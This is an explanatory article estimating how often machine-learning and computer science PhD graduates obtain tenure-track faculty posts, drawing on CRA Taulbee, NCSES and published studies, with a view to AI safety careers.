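# How many machine-learning PhD graduates become professors, and what the odds mean for AI safety careers

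## The academic career path and why AI safety researchers ask about the odds

Universities in the United States and Canada award far more computer science doctorates each year than they have professorships to fill. This matters to students of machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, and especially to those who hope to work on AI safety. AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including by making them behave as intended. Some of these students want to do that work as professors. Their chances depend on how they define "professor", how long they are willing to wait, and which graduates they compare themselves with.

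### From admission to tenure

The path starts with a doctorate. Many American programmes close applications in mid-December for a start the following autumn, according to *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a guide for junior AI safety researchers. Students take courses, join a professor's research group and write papers, usually living on a fellowship or on pay for teaching and research. People who earned doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2023 had started graduate school a median of seven years earlier, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). That figure probably includes time some students spent on master's degrees first, since the National Academies also expected students admitted in 2024 to graduate around 2029 or 2030.

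Some graduates then take a postdoc, a temporary research job under a senior professor. Across academic fields, a postdoc usually lasts two or three years, and researchers often do more than one, according to the careers guide *Academic Positions* (2021). In computer science, a postdoc is optional and sometimes comes after the job search. Chong Liu, an assistant professor at the University at Albany, signed his contract there in May 2023 while still a doctoral candidate, then spent a year as a postdoc in Chicago.

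*2022-2023 US CS Faculty Job Hunting Experiences* (Liu, 2025) describes the hiring season. Departments advertise in the autumn, and candidates apply between October and January. Each candidate sends a CV, a cover letter, a statement of past and planned research, a teaching statement and usually three letters of recommendation. Committees interview a shortlist by video between December and March and invite the most promising candidates to campus between January and April. Departments make offers from February to May.

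Many advertisements name a research area, such as AI or quantum computing, and Liu thinks applicants from other areas generally have no chance. He ranks matching the advertised area and showing promise of winning research grants above publications. This is one successful candidate's judgement, but if he is right about the advertisements, a count of all computer science vacancies overstates the number open to a machine-learning graduate.

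The campus visit takes a full day. In Liu's account, it starts at 8 a.m. with breakfast with the department chair, and at 10 the candidate gives the job talk, a one-hour research presentation. The professors in the audience judge both the research and the candidate's teaching ability, and they collect questions for the half-hour private meetings that fill much of the day. The candidate also meets the dean, and later sees the chair again to discuss salary, teaching and tenure expectations. Dinner with professors lasts until about 8 p.m. and is also part of the interview. Some universities also want a demonstration class, which UMass Lowell's *Breaking into Academia* includes in its advice to candidates.

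An offer may take two weeks to two months to arrive. The candidate then negotiates over salary, teaching load and startup funding, which covers a new professor's lab equipment and first students. Luck plays a part. Liu knew one candidate whose interviews stopped halfway because the department's budget had changed, and another who got an offer from a dream university only after higher-ranked candidates had declined. Liu himself had several offers. The number of advertised searches, or of offers, therefore differs from the number of people hired.

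Not every faculty search follows the usual calendar. *Best Practices for Hiring Teaching Faculty in Research Computing Departments* (Campbell, Floryan and colleagues) describes early-winter deadlines and spring decisions as the norm for posts that combine research and teaching, while searches for teaching posts happen all year. Washington University in St. Louis is now recruiting AI faculty across seven schools, with a single committee that reviews applications as they come in, according to *AI faculty search underway* (2026). Jennifer Furlong and Stacy Hartman of the City University of New York argue, in an opinion piece summarised in Academica's *A guide to navigating tenure-track interviews in today's market*, that the old fixed timing and format no longer hold.

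The successful candidate usually starts as an assistant professor in a tenure-track post, which leads to a review for tenure, a permanent appointment. The review normally comes about six years after hiring, though the Computing Research Association (CRA), which surveys computing departments in the United States and Canada every year, gives a range of five to nine. An assistant professor has to win grants, publish, supervise students, teach, and serve on committees, and the review weighs that record. Usually the department's tenured professors vote after reading letters from outside experts, and senior administrators make the final decision. Candidates who are denied tenure normally have to leave, while those who receive it typically become associate professors and may later become full professors.

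Someone who applies to doctoral programmes in December 2026 would start in autumn 2027 and finish between 2032 and 2034, if the degree takes five to seven years. Without a postdoc, their tenure review would fall between 2037 and 2043.

### Posts inside a university

Many people who work in academia are not on this track. The CRA's *Taulbee Survey Definition Guide* (2025) classifies academic posts by duties and contract. The Taulbee Survey is the CRA's yearly census of doctorate-granting computing departments and the main source of figures on where their graduates go.

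| Post | Main work | Usual contract | Leads to tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor | Research (40–60% of time), teaching (20–40%), committees and other service | Conditional, until the tenure review | Yes |
| Associate or full professor | The same mix | Usually permanent | Usually has it already |
| Teaching professor, lecturer, instructor | Teaching (60–80%) | 3–5 years, renewable | No |
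| Research professor, research scientist | Research (60–80%) | Typically 1 year, renewable | No |
| Postdoc | Almost entirely research, under supervision | Fixed and temporary, typically 1 year | No |

Real job titles don't fit neatly into the table's categories. Campbell and colleagues avoid the phrase "tenure-track" because many teaching posts at North American universities lead to tenure and some research posts do not. They also point out that a lecturer may have to do research at one university and not at another. Postdocs are hard to classify too, since the CRA's guide lists them under research faculty and then states that they are not faculty. CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* acknowledges that the survey had no formal definitions of these roles before 2025. Each "unit" (a responding department, school or college) sorted its own staff by label, so small shifts between categories in the older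 figures may mean little.

Visiting posts also make academic jobs harder to count. "Visiting assistant professor" can be the title of a fixed-term job for somebody with no permanent post, but a visiting professor can also be an established academic spending a year away from their home university. *2027-28 Fellows Applications are Now Open!* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), lists both one-year visiting posts and one-year postdocs that can be renewed for a second year. The visiting faculty whom CITP (2026) welcomed this September included an assistant professor from Purdue and a chaired professor from Cornell Tech. Both already had faculty jobs, so a count of "academic jobs" that included their visits would count them twice.

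### Why people drawn to AI safety ask

A professor chooses research questions and trains the people who will work on them. The National Academies found that computing faculty have historically cited autonomy and work with graduate students as reasons for accepting less pay than industry offers. Both matter more in a young field. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave argues that the field is short of "research leads", people who can originate a research agenda and teach others to do so, and that leaders at company laboratories often set the research agenda. A professorship is an obvious job for a research lead, and Stephen Casper's *Where to be an AI safety professor* proposes which kinds of university to aim for.

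The academic path also takes a long time. Gleave concedes that about five years of training look unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, within five years, but thinks the case is much better if it is ten years away. One reader replied that AI expected "within ten years" could arrive next year. Researchers don't have to wait for tenure, because a doctoral student can do safety research from the start and an assistant professor already runs a research group, but the path is still long. Other employers also want safety researchers. *AI safety technical research*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, names AI companies and independent nonprofits alongside universities. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes leaving the company to join METR, an independent evaluator of AI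 systems. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) grants that company staff have far more information and resources, but urges them to leave and offers his own nonprofit, LawZero, as an alternative. Safety researchers can therefore work independently of the companies without becoming professors, so a student deciding whether to spend years pursuing a professorship has good reason to ask how often the attempt succeeds.

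### Base rates and conditional probabilities

Suppose that 100 people finish computer science doctorates at an imaginary university in the same year, forming a cohort. Forty of them apply for tenure-track posts, and five years later 12 hold one. The cohort's placement rate, the share in a faculty post by a stated time, is 12%. For someone who knows only that a graduate belongs to this cohort, 12% is also the base rate, the best first guess at that graduate's chance.

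Now suppose the outsider learns that the graduate applied. All 12 successes came from the 40 applicants, so the chance rises to 12 in 40, or 30%. This is a conditional probability, the chance of an outcome among people who share a stated feature. In symbols:

P(post | applied) = P(post and applied) / P(applied) = 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30

The 30% rate covers only the people who applied, and the other 60 might have fared differently. Some may have stayed out because a thin publication record gave them little hope, and they would have lowered the rate. Others may have had excellent records but preferred a company's offer. Without knowing the mix, nobody can say whether the rate would have been higher or lower if everyone had applied.

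The probability that a new professor came from a particular laboratory is also different from the probability that a graduate of that laboratory became a professor. Suppose 20 of the 100 graduates came from one famous laboratory, and 6 of those 20 are among the 12 new professors. Then 30% of the laboratory's graduates became professors, which is the number a student thinking of joining would want. Half of the new professors came from the laboratory, and that figure can make a professorship sound nearly guaranteed for its members.

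### Four versions of the question

"Can I become a professor?" leaves four things open, and each of them moves the answer even for this one imaginary cohort.

The base rate depends on which posts a graduate would accept. Twelve graduates found tenure-track posts, but perhaps only 3 of those were at top-ranked departments. The base rate is therefore 12% for someone who would accept any of these posts and perhaps 3% for someone who would accept only a top department. Including lecturers and postdocs would push the figure well above 12%, but it would then measure the odds of working in a university rather than of getting a tenure-track post.

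The placement rate depends on when graduates are surveyed. If 4 of the 12 went straight from the doctorate into their posts and the other 8 first spent time as postdocs or in industry, a survey at graduation would find a placement rate of 4%, and the same survey five years later would find 12%. Both figures would be correct, but the early one doesn't indicate the prospects of a graduate who is willing to do a postdoc.

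The odds of becoming a professor depend on who is counted. They are 12% among all 100 graduates but 30% among the 40 who applied. A person who has not yet started a doctorate needs the odds for everyone who enters the programme. If 120 students entered and 20 left without a degree, those odds were 12 in 120, or 10%. Some students who wanted to be professors when they started will also have changed their minds before applying, so the success rate among those who wanted it at the start differs from the rate among those who applied.

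The count depends on which countries and departments it covers. If 9 of the 12 found posts in the United States or Canada and 3 went overseas, a survey of North American departments would miss those 3. Machine-learning graduates can also become professors outside computer science. Casper, who earned his PhD at MIT, is now an assistant professor of public policy at Harvard Kennedy School, so a count of professors in computing departments would leave him out.

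Together, these choices change the answer a great deal. If just one of the 100 graduates went straight to a top department in the United States, the answer to the strictest version of the question is 1%. The answer is 30% for the loosest version, which counts tenure-track posts of any rank, in any country, within five years, among those who applied.

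## New doctorates and vacant posts in a single year

Dividing one year's new assistant professors by the same year's new doctorates gives a rough first answer. In the 2025 Taulbee Survey, computing departments hired about 14 assistant professors for every 100 doctorates they awarded. About a third of those hires came from other universities, which leaves roughly 9 openings per 100 graduates for people entering the profession. Most of the new professors had finished their doctorates in earlier years, so neither figure is the share of a graduating class that becomes professors.

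The CRA invited 226 units to take part in the survey, and 141 responded (133 in the United States and 8 in Canada). Many skipped some questions, so the number of units behind each figure varies. The figures combine computer science, computer engineering and information. AI and machine learning account for the largest share of new doctorates, but the hiring totals do not separate them from other specialties, so the ratio for machine learning alone could be higher or lower.

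### Graduates and their first jobs

Between July 2024 and June 2025, 109 units awarded 2,198 doctorates, 1,909 of them in computer science, according to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*. It was a record year. Among units that have reported consistently since 2020, computer science doctorates rose 16% in one year and 51% in five.

The units also reported what their graduates did next. For graduates of US universities whose first job the department knew, the results were:

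| First job | Graduates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 935 | 61.7% |
| Academia, any kind of post | 488 | 32.2% |
| Government | 44 | 2.9% |
| Other or self-employed | 37 | 2.4% |
| Unemployed | 11 | 0.7% |
| Total | 1,515 | 100% |

Departments did not know what another 578 US graduates, or 28% of the total, went on to do. The academic share would fall to 23% if none of them went into academia and rise to 51% if all of them did. The unemployment figure may be less reliable than the others, because graduates without jobs may be harder to trace. The academic share also varies considerably from year to year. Among the units that report consistently, it was 40% in 2024 and 33% in 2025.

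"Academia" in this table includes postdocs, lecturers and research staff as well as assistant professors, so the share who went straight into a tenure-track post is far smaller than 32%.

### Searches and hires

In the same twelve months, units tried to fill 388 assistant professor posts and filled 303 of them, or 78%, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*. They also filled 26 of 46 associate professor posts and 31 of 43 full professor posts. The calculations below exclude these senior posts because new graduates seldom compete for them.

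Units gave the previous position of 218 new assistant professors. Of these, 82 (38%) were recent postdocs, 74 (34%) came from other schools, and about 37 (17%) were new PhDs. The CRA's text does not list origins for the remaining 25 or so, but most probably came from industry, the only other origin in its totals for all roles.

Few graduates go straight from the doctorate to a tenure-track post. If the people hired in all 303 filled searches had the same mix of origins, about 50 of them were new PhDs. That is about 2 for every 100 doctorates awarded, compared with 32 in 100 whose first job was in academia. Even allowing for posts at colleges outside the survey, most graduates who stay in universities probably start as postdocs or in other non-tenure-track jobs.

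### The arithmetic

The simplest ratio divides filled searches by doctorates:

303 / 2,198 = 0.138, or about 14%

This overstates the room for newcomers because it includes lateral hires, who already hold a faculty post at another university. Suppose University A hires a professor from University B, and B fills the gap with a recent postdoc. The survey would record two filled searches, but only one person has entered the profession. Taking out the 34% of hires who came from other schools gives:

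303 × (1 − 0.34) = 200

200 / 2,198 = 0.091, or about 9%

The 34% may include some newcomers, though. The questionnaire, the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Main Survey 2025*, has a column for people who "came from another academic institution", which need not mean a faculty post. Its column for new PhDs covers only people who received the degree after July 1, 2025. Someone who graduated in May 2025 and became an assistant professor that August fits neither that column nor the one for postdocs, so a department could reasonably have entered them as coming from another institution. If many departments did so, the share of newcomers is higher than 9%, but it cannot exceed 14%, the figure that counts every hire.

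The result also depends on which hiring figure is used. Units reported 303 filled searches for 2024–25, but the gender and ethnicity tables, which cover people starting work between July 2025 and June 2026, include only 246 new assistant professors. Some of the difference may come from start dates outside that window, and some from units that answered only one of the questions. Of the 218 hires with a known origin, 74 came from other schools. The remaining 144 newcomers are equal to 6.6% of the year's doctorates. That figure is probably too low because it leaves out hires of unknown origin.

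Missing units distort the ratio much less. The doctorates came from 109 units and the filled searches from 101, but comparing the averages per unit (3.0 hires and 20.2 doctorates) gives 15% instead of 14%.

### What the survey misses

Several groups of people and posts fall outside the calculation, and they pull the result in different directions.

The largest omission is probably posts at colleges and universities that hire people with doctorates but do not award computing doctorates themselves. The Taulbee Survey does not cover these institutions. *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* (Wills, 2023) reports that 423 institutions advertised 865 tenure-track computer science posts in the 2024 hiring season. The Taulbee units reported 477 tenure-track searches at all ranks a year later. Part of the gap comes from doctoral departments that did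 not answer the survey, and those departments produce graduates as well as vacancies.

If institutions filled 78% of the 865 posts in Wills's count, and 34% of the hires came from other schools, about 445 posts went to newcomers, equal to 20% of the 2,198 doctorates. The true figure should be lower, because the 865 posts include vacancies at departments whose graduates are missing from the 2,198. Still, the 9% figure understates the openings for a graduate who would be happy at a teaching-focused college.

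Posts abroad add less. Of the 1,472 US graduates whose location the departments knew, 92, or about 6%, took a first job outside the United States and Canada. Those jobs were in companies as well as universities, so the number of tenure-track posts among them must be small. A survey of first jobs misses the graduates who move abroad after a postdoc.

Because the number of doctorates has grown, the ratio also understates the odds for the people who were hired. A postdoc who became an assistant professor in 2025 had graduated in an earlier, smaller class. If doctorates across all the units grew at the same rate as in the units that reported consistently, about 1,890 people graduated in 2024. Dividing the 200 newcomers by that number gives 10.6%.

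Hires with foreign doctorates, by contrast, inflate the 9%. Someone who trained in Zurich or Beijing can take one of the 303 posts without being among the 2,198 graduates. The questionnaire sorts new professors by their previous job rather than by where they earned their doctorate, so the number of such hires is unknown. If one newcomer in ten had trained outside the United States and Canada, the 9% would fall to about 8%. Hires with doctorates in statistics, mathematics or electrical engineering have the same effect, though some computer science graduates also become professors in other departments.

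The 2024–25 academic year may have been unusual. UChicago CS's *University of Chicago PhD Graduates Secure Tenure Track Faculty Positions* quotes a description of it as one of the most challenging in recent history, with numerous top departments freezing hiring or changing their priorities partway through. The article celebrates the department's own graduates, whose success looks better in a hard market. But if the description is accurate, a count from that year understates how many people departments hire in an ordinary year.

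After these corrections, a reasonable estimate is that doctorate-granting computing departments have about 10 tenure-track openings for every 100 PhD students they graduate. Including openings at all institutions raises the number, perhaps to the mid-teens, but the evidence for that is weaker.

### Refused offers

Departments left 85 of their 388 assistant professor posts unfilled. This can make posts look plentiful, especially since the most common reason was that candidates had turned down offers. That accounted for 45 (46%) of the 98 reasons units gave. Another 21 were that the unit had not found anyone who met its hiring goals, 15 that the search was still going on, and 7 that administrators were keeping the post vacant.

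The Computing Research Association's summary describes the 98 as units, but its table gives a total of 74 units. Each unit could tick several reasons, so the 98 may be a count of reasons. If so, about 61% of units with an unfilled position had an offer refused. The question also covered every kind of post, from full professor to postdoc, so the answers do not show how many of the 85 assistant professor vacancies were due to refusals.

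Refused offers are common even when candidates far outnumber posts, because departments tend to want the same few people. Suppose three departments have one post each, and the same ten candidates apply to all three. Every department makes its first offer to the same candidate, who can accept only one. By the time the other two departments turn to their second choices, those people may have taken jobs elsewhere, or the departments may prefer to search again the following year. If either happens, two posts stay empty even though nine of the ten candidates were not hired by any of the three departments. Liu's account of his own search fits this pattern.

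The CRA did not ask where candidates who turned down offers went. If they took posts at other universities, their refusals did not change the total number of openings. If they joined companies, they left openings that less sought-after candidates might have filled if departments had been willing to hire them. The 21 reports that no suitable person could be found suggest that some departments would rather leave a post empty than hire someone who doesn't meet their criteria.

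The unfilled posts are too few to provide jobs for many graduates. If departments had filled all 388 posts, with the same share going to people from other schools, about 256 newcomers would have found posts instead of 200, and the ratio would have risen from 9% to 12%.

### Anticipated hiring is a headcount

The same CRA survey also gives a much larger number: "anticipated hiring" of 1,645 assistant professors in the next year. Comparing this with the 2,198 doctorates could mislead readers by suggesting that there are about three openings for every four graduates.

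But 1,645 is the total number of assistant professors that units expected to employ. In its questionnaire, the Computing Research Association told them to project their total staff for each year, "not changes from the current year". The units that made the projection already had 1,475 assistant professors, so they expected a net increase of 170.

The number of vacancies will differ from 170 as well. Departments must also replace assistant professors who are promoted or leave, so they could run more than 170 searches. But the projections are only plans, and departments may not have the money to carry them out. The CRA told units that were unsure of their plans to estimate or assume no change.

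### The steady-state limit

A single year's hiring can be unusually good or bad, but the number of graduates who can become professors is also limited in the long run. Each professor trains many more graduates than the one needed to replace them.

Take a profession with a fixed number of posts, N. If each professor works for T years, then in a typical year N / T of them leave and create vacancies. If each professor graduates g doctoral students a year, there are g × N new doctorates. Dividing the second number by the first gives the number of graduates for each vacancy:

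(g × N) / (N / T) = g × T

The number of posts, N, cancels out, so the result depends only on how fast professors produce graduates and how long they keep their jobs.

According to the Computing Research Association, the median programme in the survey awards about 0.45 doctorates a year for each tenure-track professor. A median gives small programmes as much weight as large ones, but the totals produce a similar ratio. The association's *Faculty Demographics* counts 4,791 professors (1,563 assistant, 1,265 associate and 1,963 full), and dividing 2,198 doctorates by that total gives 0.46. The true average is probably a little higher, since the faculty count appears to include some units that reported no doctorates.

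With a 30-year career, the calculation is:

0.45 × 30 = 13.5 graduates for each vacancy

1 / 13.5 = 0.074, or about 7%

Over a career, the typical professor therefore trains 13 or 14 people, and only one of them can take over the professor's post. A few of the others could become professors if the number of posts grew, but otherwise they must all work elsewhere, however good they are.

*Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings* (Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue, 2013) makes the same argument using the basic reproductive number, R₀, from epidemiology. For a disease, R₀ is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. For professors, it is the average number of new PhDs each one produces over a career. Larson and colleagues found an average of 7.8 in US engineering, so in a steady state only 1 graduate in 7.8, or 12.8%, could get an academic post.

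Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, extended the analysis to 2006–2021 and gave separate figures for computer science. For 2018–2021, excluding 2019 because of data errors, they estimated that about 87% of graduates from computer science departments inside engineering schools, and 88% from those outside, would not get a tenure-track post in their field. About 12 or 13 graduates in 100 would therefore get one, compared with 7 in the calculation above.

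Most of the difference comes from the assumed length of a career, which Roy and colleagues set at 20 years instead of 30. At 0.45 doctorates a year, a 20-year career means 9 graduates per vacancy and a limit of 11%. The rest comes from their somewhat lower rate of graduates per professor, about 0.4 a year.

### How long professors stay

The survey's data on departures help to choose between 20 and 30 years. In 2025, 109 units reported losing 267 full-time faculty:

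| Reason | Faculty |
|---|---|
| Retired | 105 |
| Took an academic position elsewhere | 101 |
| Took a non-academic position | 20 |
| Switched to part-time work | 11 |
| Died | 5 |
| Other or unknown | 25 |

The 101 people who moved to other universities each left one post and filled another, which opened no net places for newcomers. So at most 166 people left the profession. The 110 units that projected their future staffing had about 5,230 full-time faculty, not counting postdocs. If these were mostly the same units, at most about 3.2% of their faculty left the profession that year. If careers averaged 20 years and the number of faculty stayed constant, 5% would leave each year.

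This evidence favours the longer career but isn't conclusive. The departures include lecturers and research staff, who may come and go faster than tenured professors. Computing departments have also grown, so they have relatively few people near retirement, and their exit rate is lower than it would be in a profession of constant size. Allowing for that growth could bring the typical career down to about 25 years. The steady-state limit would then be about 9%, between the 7% and 11% from the two assumptions.

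Only 20 of the 267 departures were for non-academic jobs. Industry hires most new computing PhDs but few existing professors, so its recruitment creates few faculty vacancies.

### How growth relaxes the limit

The derivation assumed that universities never add posts. In *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering*, Ghaffarzadegan and Xu (2018) simulated the academic workforce without this assumption. In their model, posts open when professors retire, fail to get tenure or leave for other work, and when universities expand.

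In symbols, if a fraction e of professors leaves each year and the number of posts grows by a fraction r, there are N × (e + r) openings. The share of graduates who can fill them is:

(e + r) / g

The table uses this formula with 0.45 doctorates per professor and one professor in 30 leaving each year, which is close to the rate in the survey.

| Yearly change in posts | Openings per 100 professors | Graduates per opening | Share of graduates who can enter |
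|---|---|---|---|
| −1% | 2.3 | 19.3 | 5% |
| None | 3.3 | 13.5 | 7% |
| +1% | 4.3 | 10.4 | 10% |
| +2.3% | 5.6 | 8.0 | 13% |

The last row matches recent experience. Among units that reported consistently, the number of assistant, associate and full professors rose from 2,955 in 2020 to 3,318 in 2025, an average of 2.3% a year. That growth adds more than two openings a year per 100 professors to the three or so that departures create. A change in growth therefore has a large effect on the odds, and a period of shrinkage would hurt new graduates much more than the profession as a whole.

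The growth was uneven, and all three ranks shrank in 2025, by 6.6% for assistant professors, 1.1% for associate professors and 5.4% for full professors. These declines are hard to reconcile with the hiring data, because units filled 360 tenure-track posts and reported only 267 departures from all full-time posts, including teaching posts. The two sets of figures cover different units, and some new hires may not have started yet. The CRA's new definitions of faculty roles may also explain some of the apparent fall.

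The number of professors could not plausibly grow fast enough to give every new PhD a post. At these departure and graduation rates, it would have to rise by about 42% a year, doubling roughly every two years, and the new professors would then train students of their own.

The limit alone does not prove that universities produce too many PhDs. A critic in Discover Magazine pointed out that Larson and colleagues treat every graduate as a would-be professor, when many choose to leave academic research and never compete for these posts. Larson and colleagues acknowledged that people opt out but did not estimate how many. If only half of graduates wanted a professorship, a limit of 9% for all graduates would allow up to 18% of that half to get one.

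## The share of graduates who hold faculty posts five years later

Within five years of finishing, about one in ten computing graduates gets a tenure-track post at a US university that awards doctorates. The share is nearer one in six if posts at other four-year colleges count as well. Published figures range more widely than this, mainly because they count different posts and different people:

| Posts counted | People compared | Share |
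|---|---|---|
| Tenured or tenure-track, at US universities that award PhDs, within five years | Mathematics and computing graduates of 2006–2015 with traceable papers | 12.7% |
| Openings in a profession of constant size, assuming 20-year careers | Computer science graduates of 2018–2021 | 12–13% |
| Tenure-track, at any college in any country, arranged by graduation | Computer science graduates of 2024 | 9% |
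| Tenured or tenure-track, at any US four-year institution, less than ten years on | People with computing doctorates working in the US in 2023 | 20% |

### Why it helps to follow one class

Most new assistant professors graduated in earlier years, so the one-year ratio compares them with the wrong class. Suppose a field fills 15 posts a year, always with people who graduated five years earlier, and its graduating class has grown from 100 to 200 over those five years. The one-year ratio is 15 in 200, or 7.5%, but 15 of the 100 earlier graduates became professors, or 15%.

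Following a class also avoids the need to correct for lateral hires and for professors with foreign doctorates.

A graduate's first job also depends on the economy. *Career Transitions and Trajectories* (2018) matched about 10,000 people with computing doctorates from the top 50 US programmes to their LinkedIn profiles. Most went straight into industry, but the number starting postdocs spiked between 2009 and 2012, after the recession began. A survey of first jobs in those years would have recorded the postdocs but missed any who later became professors.

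The drawback is the wait. Nobody can know the five-year placement rate of the class of 2025 until 2030.

### Matching graduates to faculty lists

The largest recent study of this kind is *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes*, by Hong, Liu and Ni (2026). They matched the advisers named in a database of US dissertations to lists of 310,303 tenured and tenure-track professors at 393 US universities that award PhDs. The lists cover 2011 to 2020. They then searched for the students' papers in OpenAlex, an open index of research publications. This produced 250,838 adviser–student pairs from 312 universities, in five broad fields. The study mainly examines how an adviser's seniority relates to students' later careers, but a supplementary table gives placement rates for all students by field and year.

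To calculate those rates, Hong and colleagues checked whether each person who graduated between 2006 and 2015 appeared on a faculty list within five years. The first four columns below come from their counts for mathematics and computing, added up across advisers. The last column is the placement rate multiplied by the share of graduates whose papers they found.

| Class | Graduates | Got a post | Placement rate | Papers found for | Rate if the rest got no posts |
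|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1,250 | 175 | 14.0% | 74.0% | 10.4% |
| 2007 | 1,247 | 157 | 12.6% | 73.6% | 9.3% |
| 2008 | 1,259 | 165 | 13.1% | 76.3% | 10.0% |
| 2009 | 1,519 | 209 | 13.8% | 79.1% | 10.9% |
| 2010 | 1,623 | 214 | 13.2% | 79.9% | 10.5% |
| 2011 | 1,643 | 195 | 11.9% | 80.7% | 9.6% |
| 2012 | 1,331 | 173 | 13.0% | 81.2% | 10.6% |
| 2013 | 1,938 | 239 | 12.3% | 82.1% | 10.1% |
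| 2014 | 1,745 | 207 | 11.9% | 81.9% | 9.7% |
| 2015 | 1,831 | 218 | 11.9% | 81.8% | 9.7% |

Over the ten years, 1,952 of 15,386 graduates (12.7%) got a faculty post. This leaves out the roughly one-fifth of graduates whose papers the researchers could not find. Some of them probably had common names or incomplete records, and others may never have published. People without publications seldom become professors at research universities, so leaving them out inflates the rate. If none of the missing graduates got a post, the ten-year rate falls to about 10%. The true rate is between 10% and 12.7%, probably nearer the lower figure.

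The corrected rate also stays close to 10% throughout, while the published rate falls gradually from 14.0% to 11.9%. The correction allows for the fact that the researchers found papers for a growing share of graduates over those years, so the published decline is not good evidence of a worsening job market.

In this study, a success means a tenured or tenure-track post of any rank. The lists include departments outside computing, so a computer science PhD who joined a business school could count. Lecturers, research staff and postdocs do not count, nor do professors in Canada, overseas, or at colleges that award no PhDs. A graduate who took six years to find a post also counts as a failure.

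The field is also broader than computer science, because it includes mathematicians and statisticians. Machine-learning students from electrical engineering departments are probably counted under engineering, where 3,234 of 39,572 graduates (8.2%) got a faculty post within five years.

### The engineering estimate

Roy and colleagues put the average chance of a tenure-track post at 12.4% for engineering PhDs between 2006 and 2021. Its closeness to the 12.7% for mathematics and computing is a coincidence. Roy and colleagues used the steady-state formula and did not follow any graduates. The figure is an average of yearly estimates, each covering a whole career, so a graduate who applies three years running does not get a separate 12.4% chance each year.

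The 12.4% estimate is better compared with the 8.2% of engineering graduates whom Hong and colleagues found in faculty posts. Most of the gap could come from the assumption that professors work for only 20 years. If they worked for 30, vacancies would arise a third less often and the estimate would fall to 8.3%. This close match must be partly luck, because the formula also counts posts filled by people with foreign doctorates as openings for US graduates, and the five-year window misses graduates who become faculty later. Still, it suggests that 30 years is the more realistic assumption.

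The engineering estimate fell from 18.5% in 2006 to 10.9% in 2014 and then settled between 11.3% and 12%. The computer science estimate changed less, from about 14% for 2006–2009 to between 12% and 13% for 2018–2021. If careers last 30 years, those figures fall to roughly 8% to 10%, close to the corrected rate for mathematics and computing.

### Jobs arranged by graduation

In its Survey of Earned Doctorates, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency, asks everyone who completes a research doctorate in the United States about their plans. More than 90% of graduates usually respond. The 2024 results are in NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex*.

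Of the 1,553 computer science graduates who reported their plans, 54.9% had a definite job other than a postdoc. Of those with jobs, 28.0% were going to work in academia, and 60.7% of the academic jobs were tenure-track. Multiplying the three gives the share of all respondents with a tenure-track job:

0.549 × 0.280 × 0.607 = 0.093, or about 9%

The 28% excludes the 21.6% of graduates who had arranged postdocs, most of whom will work in universities, and its denominator omits the 21.4% who were still looking for a job or further study. It is therefore not the share of all graduates who go into academia.

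The same calculation gives 12.5% for women and 8.3% for men. Women were less likely than men to have a job arranged, but those who had one were much more likely to be going into academia. Only 370 women answered, so the difference depends on a few dozen people.

For computing as a whole, including information science and related fields, the share with a tenure-track job was 10.5% in 2024, up from the 8.6% implied by the National Academies' figures for 2023. That is only one year's rise, and the long-term trend is downward. According to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, academia accounted for 53% of the non-postdoc US jobs that computing graduates had arranged in 2004, and 28% in 2024.

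These results differ from the Taulbee data, in which only about 2 new PhDs moved straight into assistant professorships for every 100 doctorates, partly because the two surveys count different jobs. Unlike Taulbee, NCSES includes teaching-focused colleges, two-year colleges and foreign universities. It also counts graduates returning to a job they held before the doctorate as having a "definite commitment", so a lecturer from abroad who took leave to earn an American PhD could appear among the 9%. Taulbee's narrow category for new PhDs adds to the gap. NCSES relies on graduates' own descriptions of their jobs, and some may use "tenure-track" loosely.

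Many of the postdocs will become professors later. Denton, Borrego and Knight (2022), whom Roy and colleagues cite, found that about 33% of postdocs in the physical sciences and engineering had a tenure-track post within five or six years of the PhD. If the same were true of computer science, postdocs would add about 7 percentage points (21.6% × 0.33) to the 9% who already had posts, for a total of about 16%. This leaves out anyone who first works in industry or was still looking for a job at graduation, but it also assumes that everyone who planned to start a tenure-track job did so.

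### Less than ten years after the doctorate

NCSES also runs the Survey of Doctorate Recipients, which samples people who already hold US doctorates. It covers posts at teaching-focused colleges that Hong and colleagues missed. Calculating a rate requires two of its 2023 tables. *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers in 4-year educational institutions* gives the number of professors, and *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate* gives the number of people working in any job.

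| Time since computing doctorate | Tenured or tenure-track | Working in the US | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than ten years | 3,150 | 15,950 | 20% |
| Ten years or more | 6,100 | 20,400 | 30% |

The two tables group years since the doctorate slightly differently, so people exactly ten years out are counted in the first row's denominator but in the second row's numerator. Correcting this would raise the 20% to about 22% and lower the 30% to about 28%.

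The first row covers about ten graduating classes at one point in time, including some that had only just graduated. On average, these people had finished their doctorates around five years earlier, so the figure is a rough substitute for a five-year rate. The 20% is a sample estimate, and the published standard errors imply that the true share could easily be anywhere from 16% to 23%.

The denominator also leaves out graduates who moved abroad. NCSES's *Non-U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by field of doctorate* counts 2,150 recent computing graduates working outside the United States. Including them lowers the share with a US professorship to 17%. Some of them will be professors in other countries, so the share with a tenure-track post anywhere is a little higher.

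This is still well above the 10% to 12.7% in Hong and colleagues' data, but the type of employer can explain most of the difference. If 17% of graduates have a post at a US four-year institution and 10% have one at a university that awards PhDs, about two in five of the professors must work at institutions that don't award PhDs. This is plausible because Wills counted far more tenure-track posts across all institutions than the departments in the Taulbee Survey reported.

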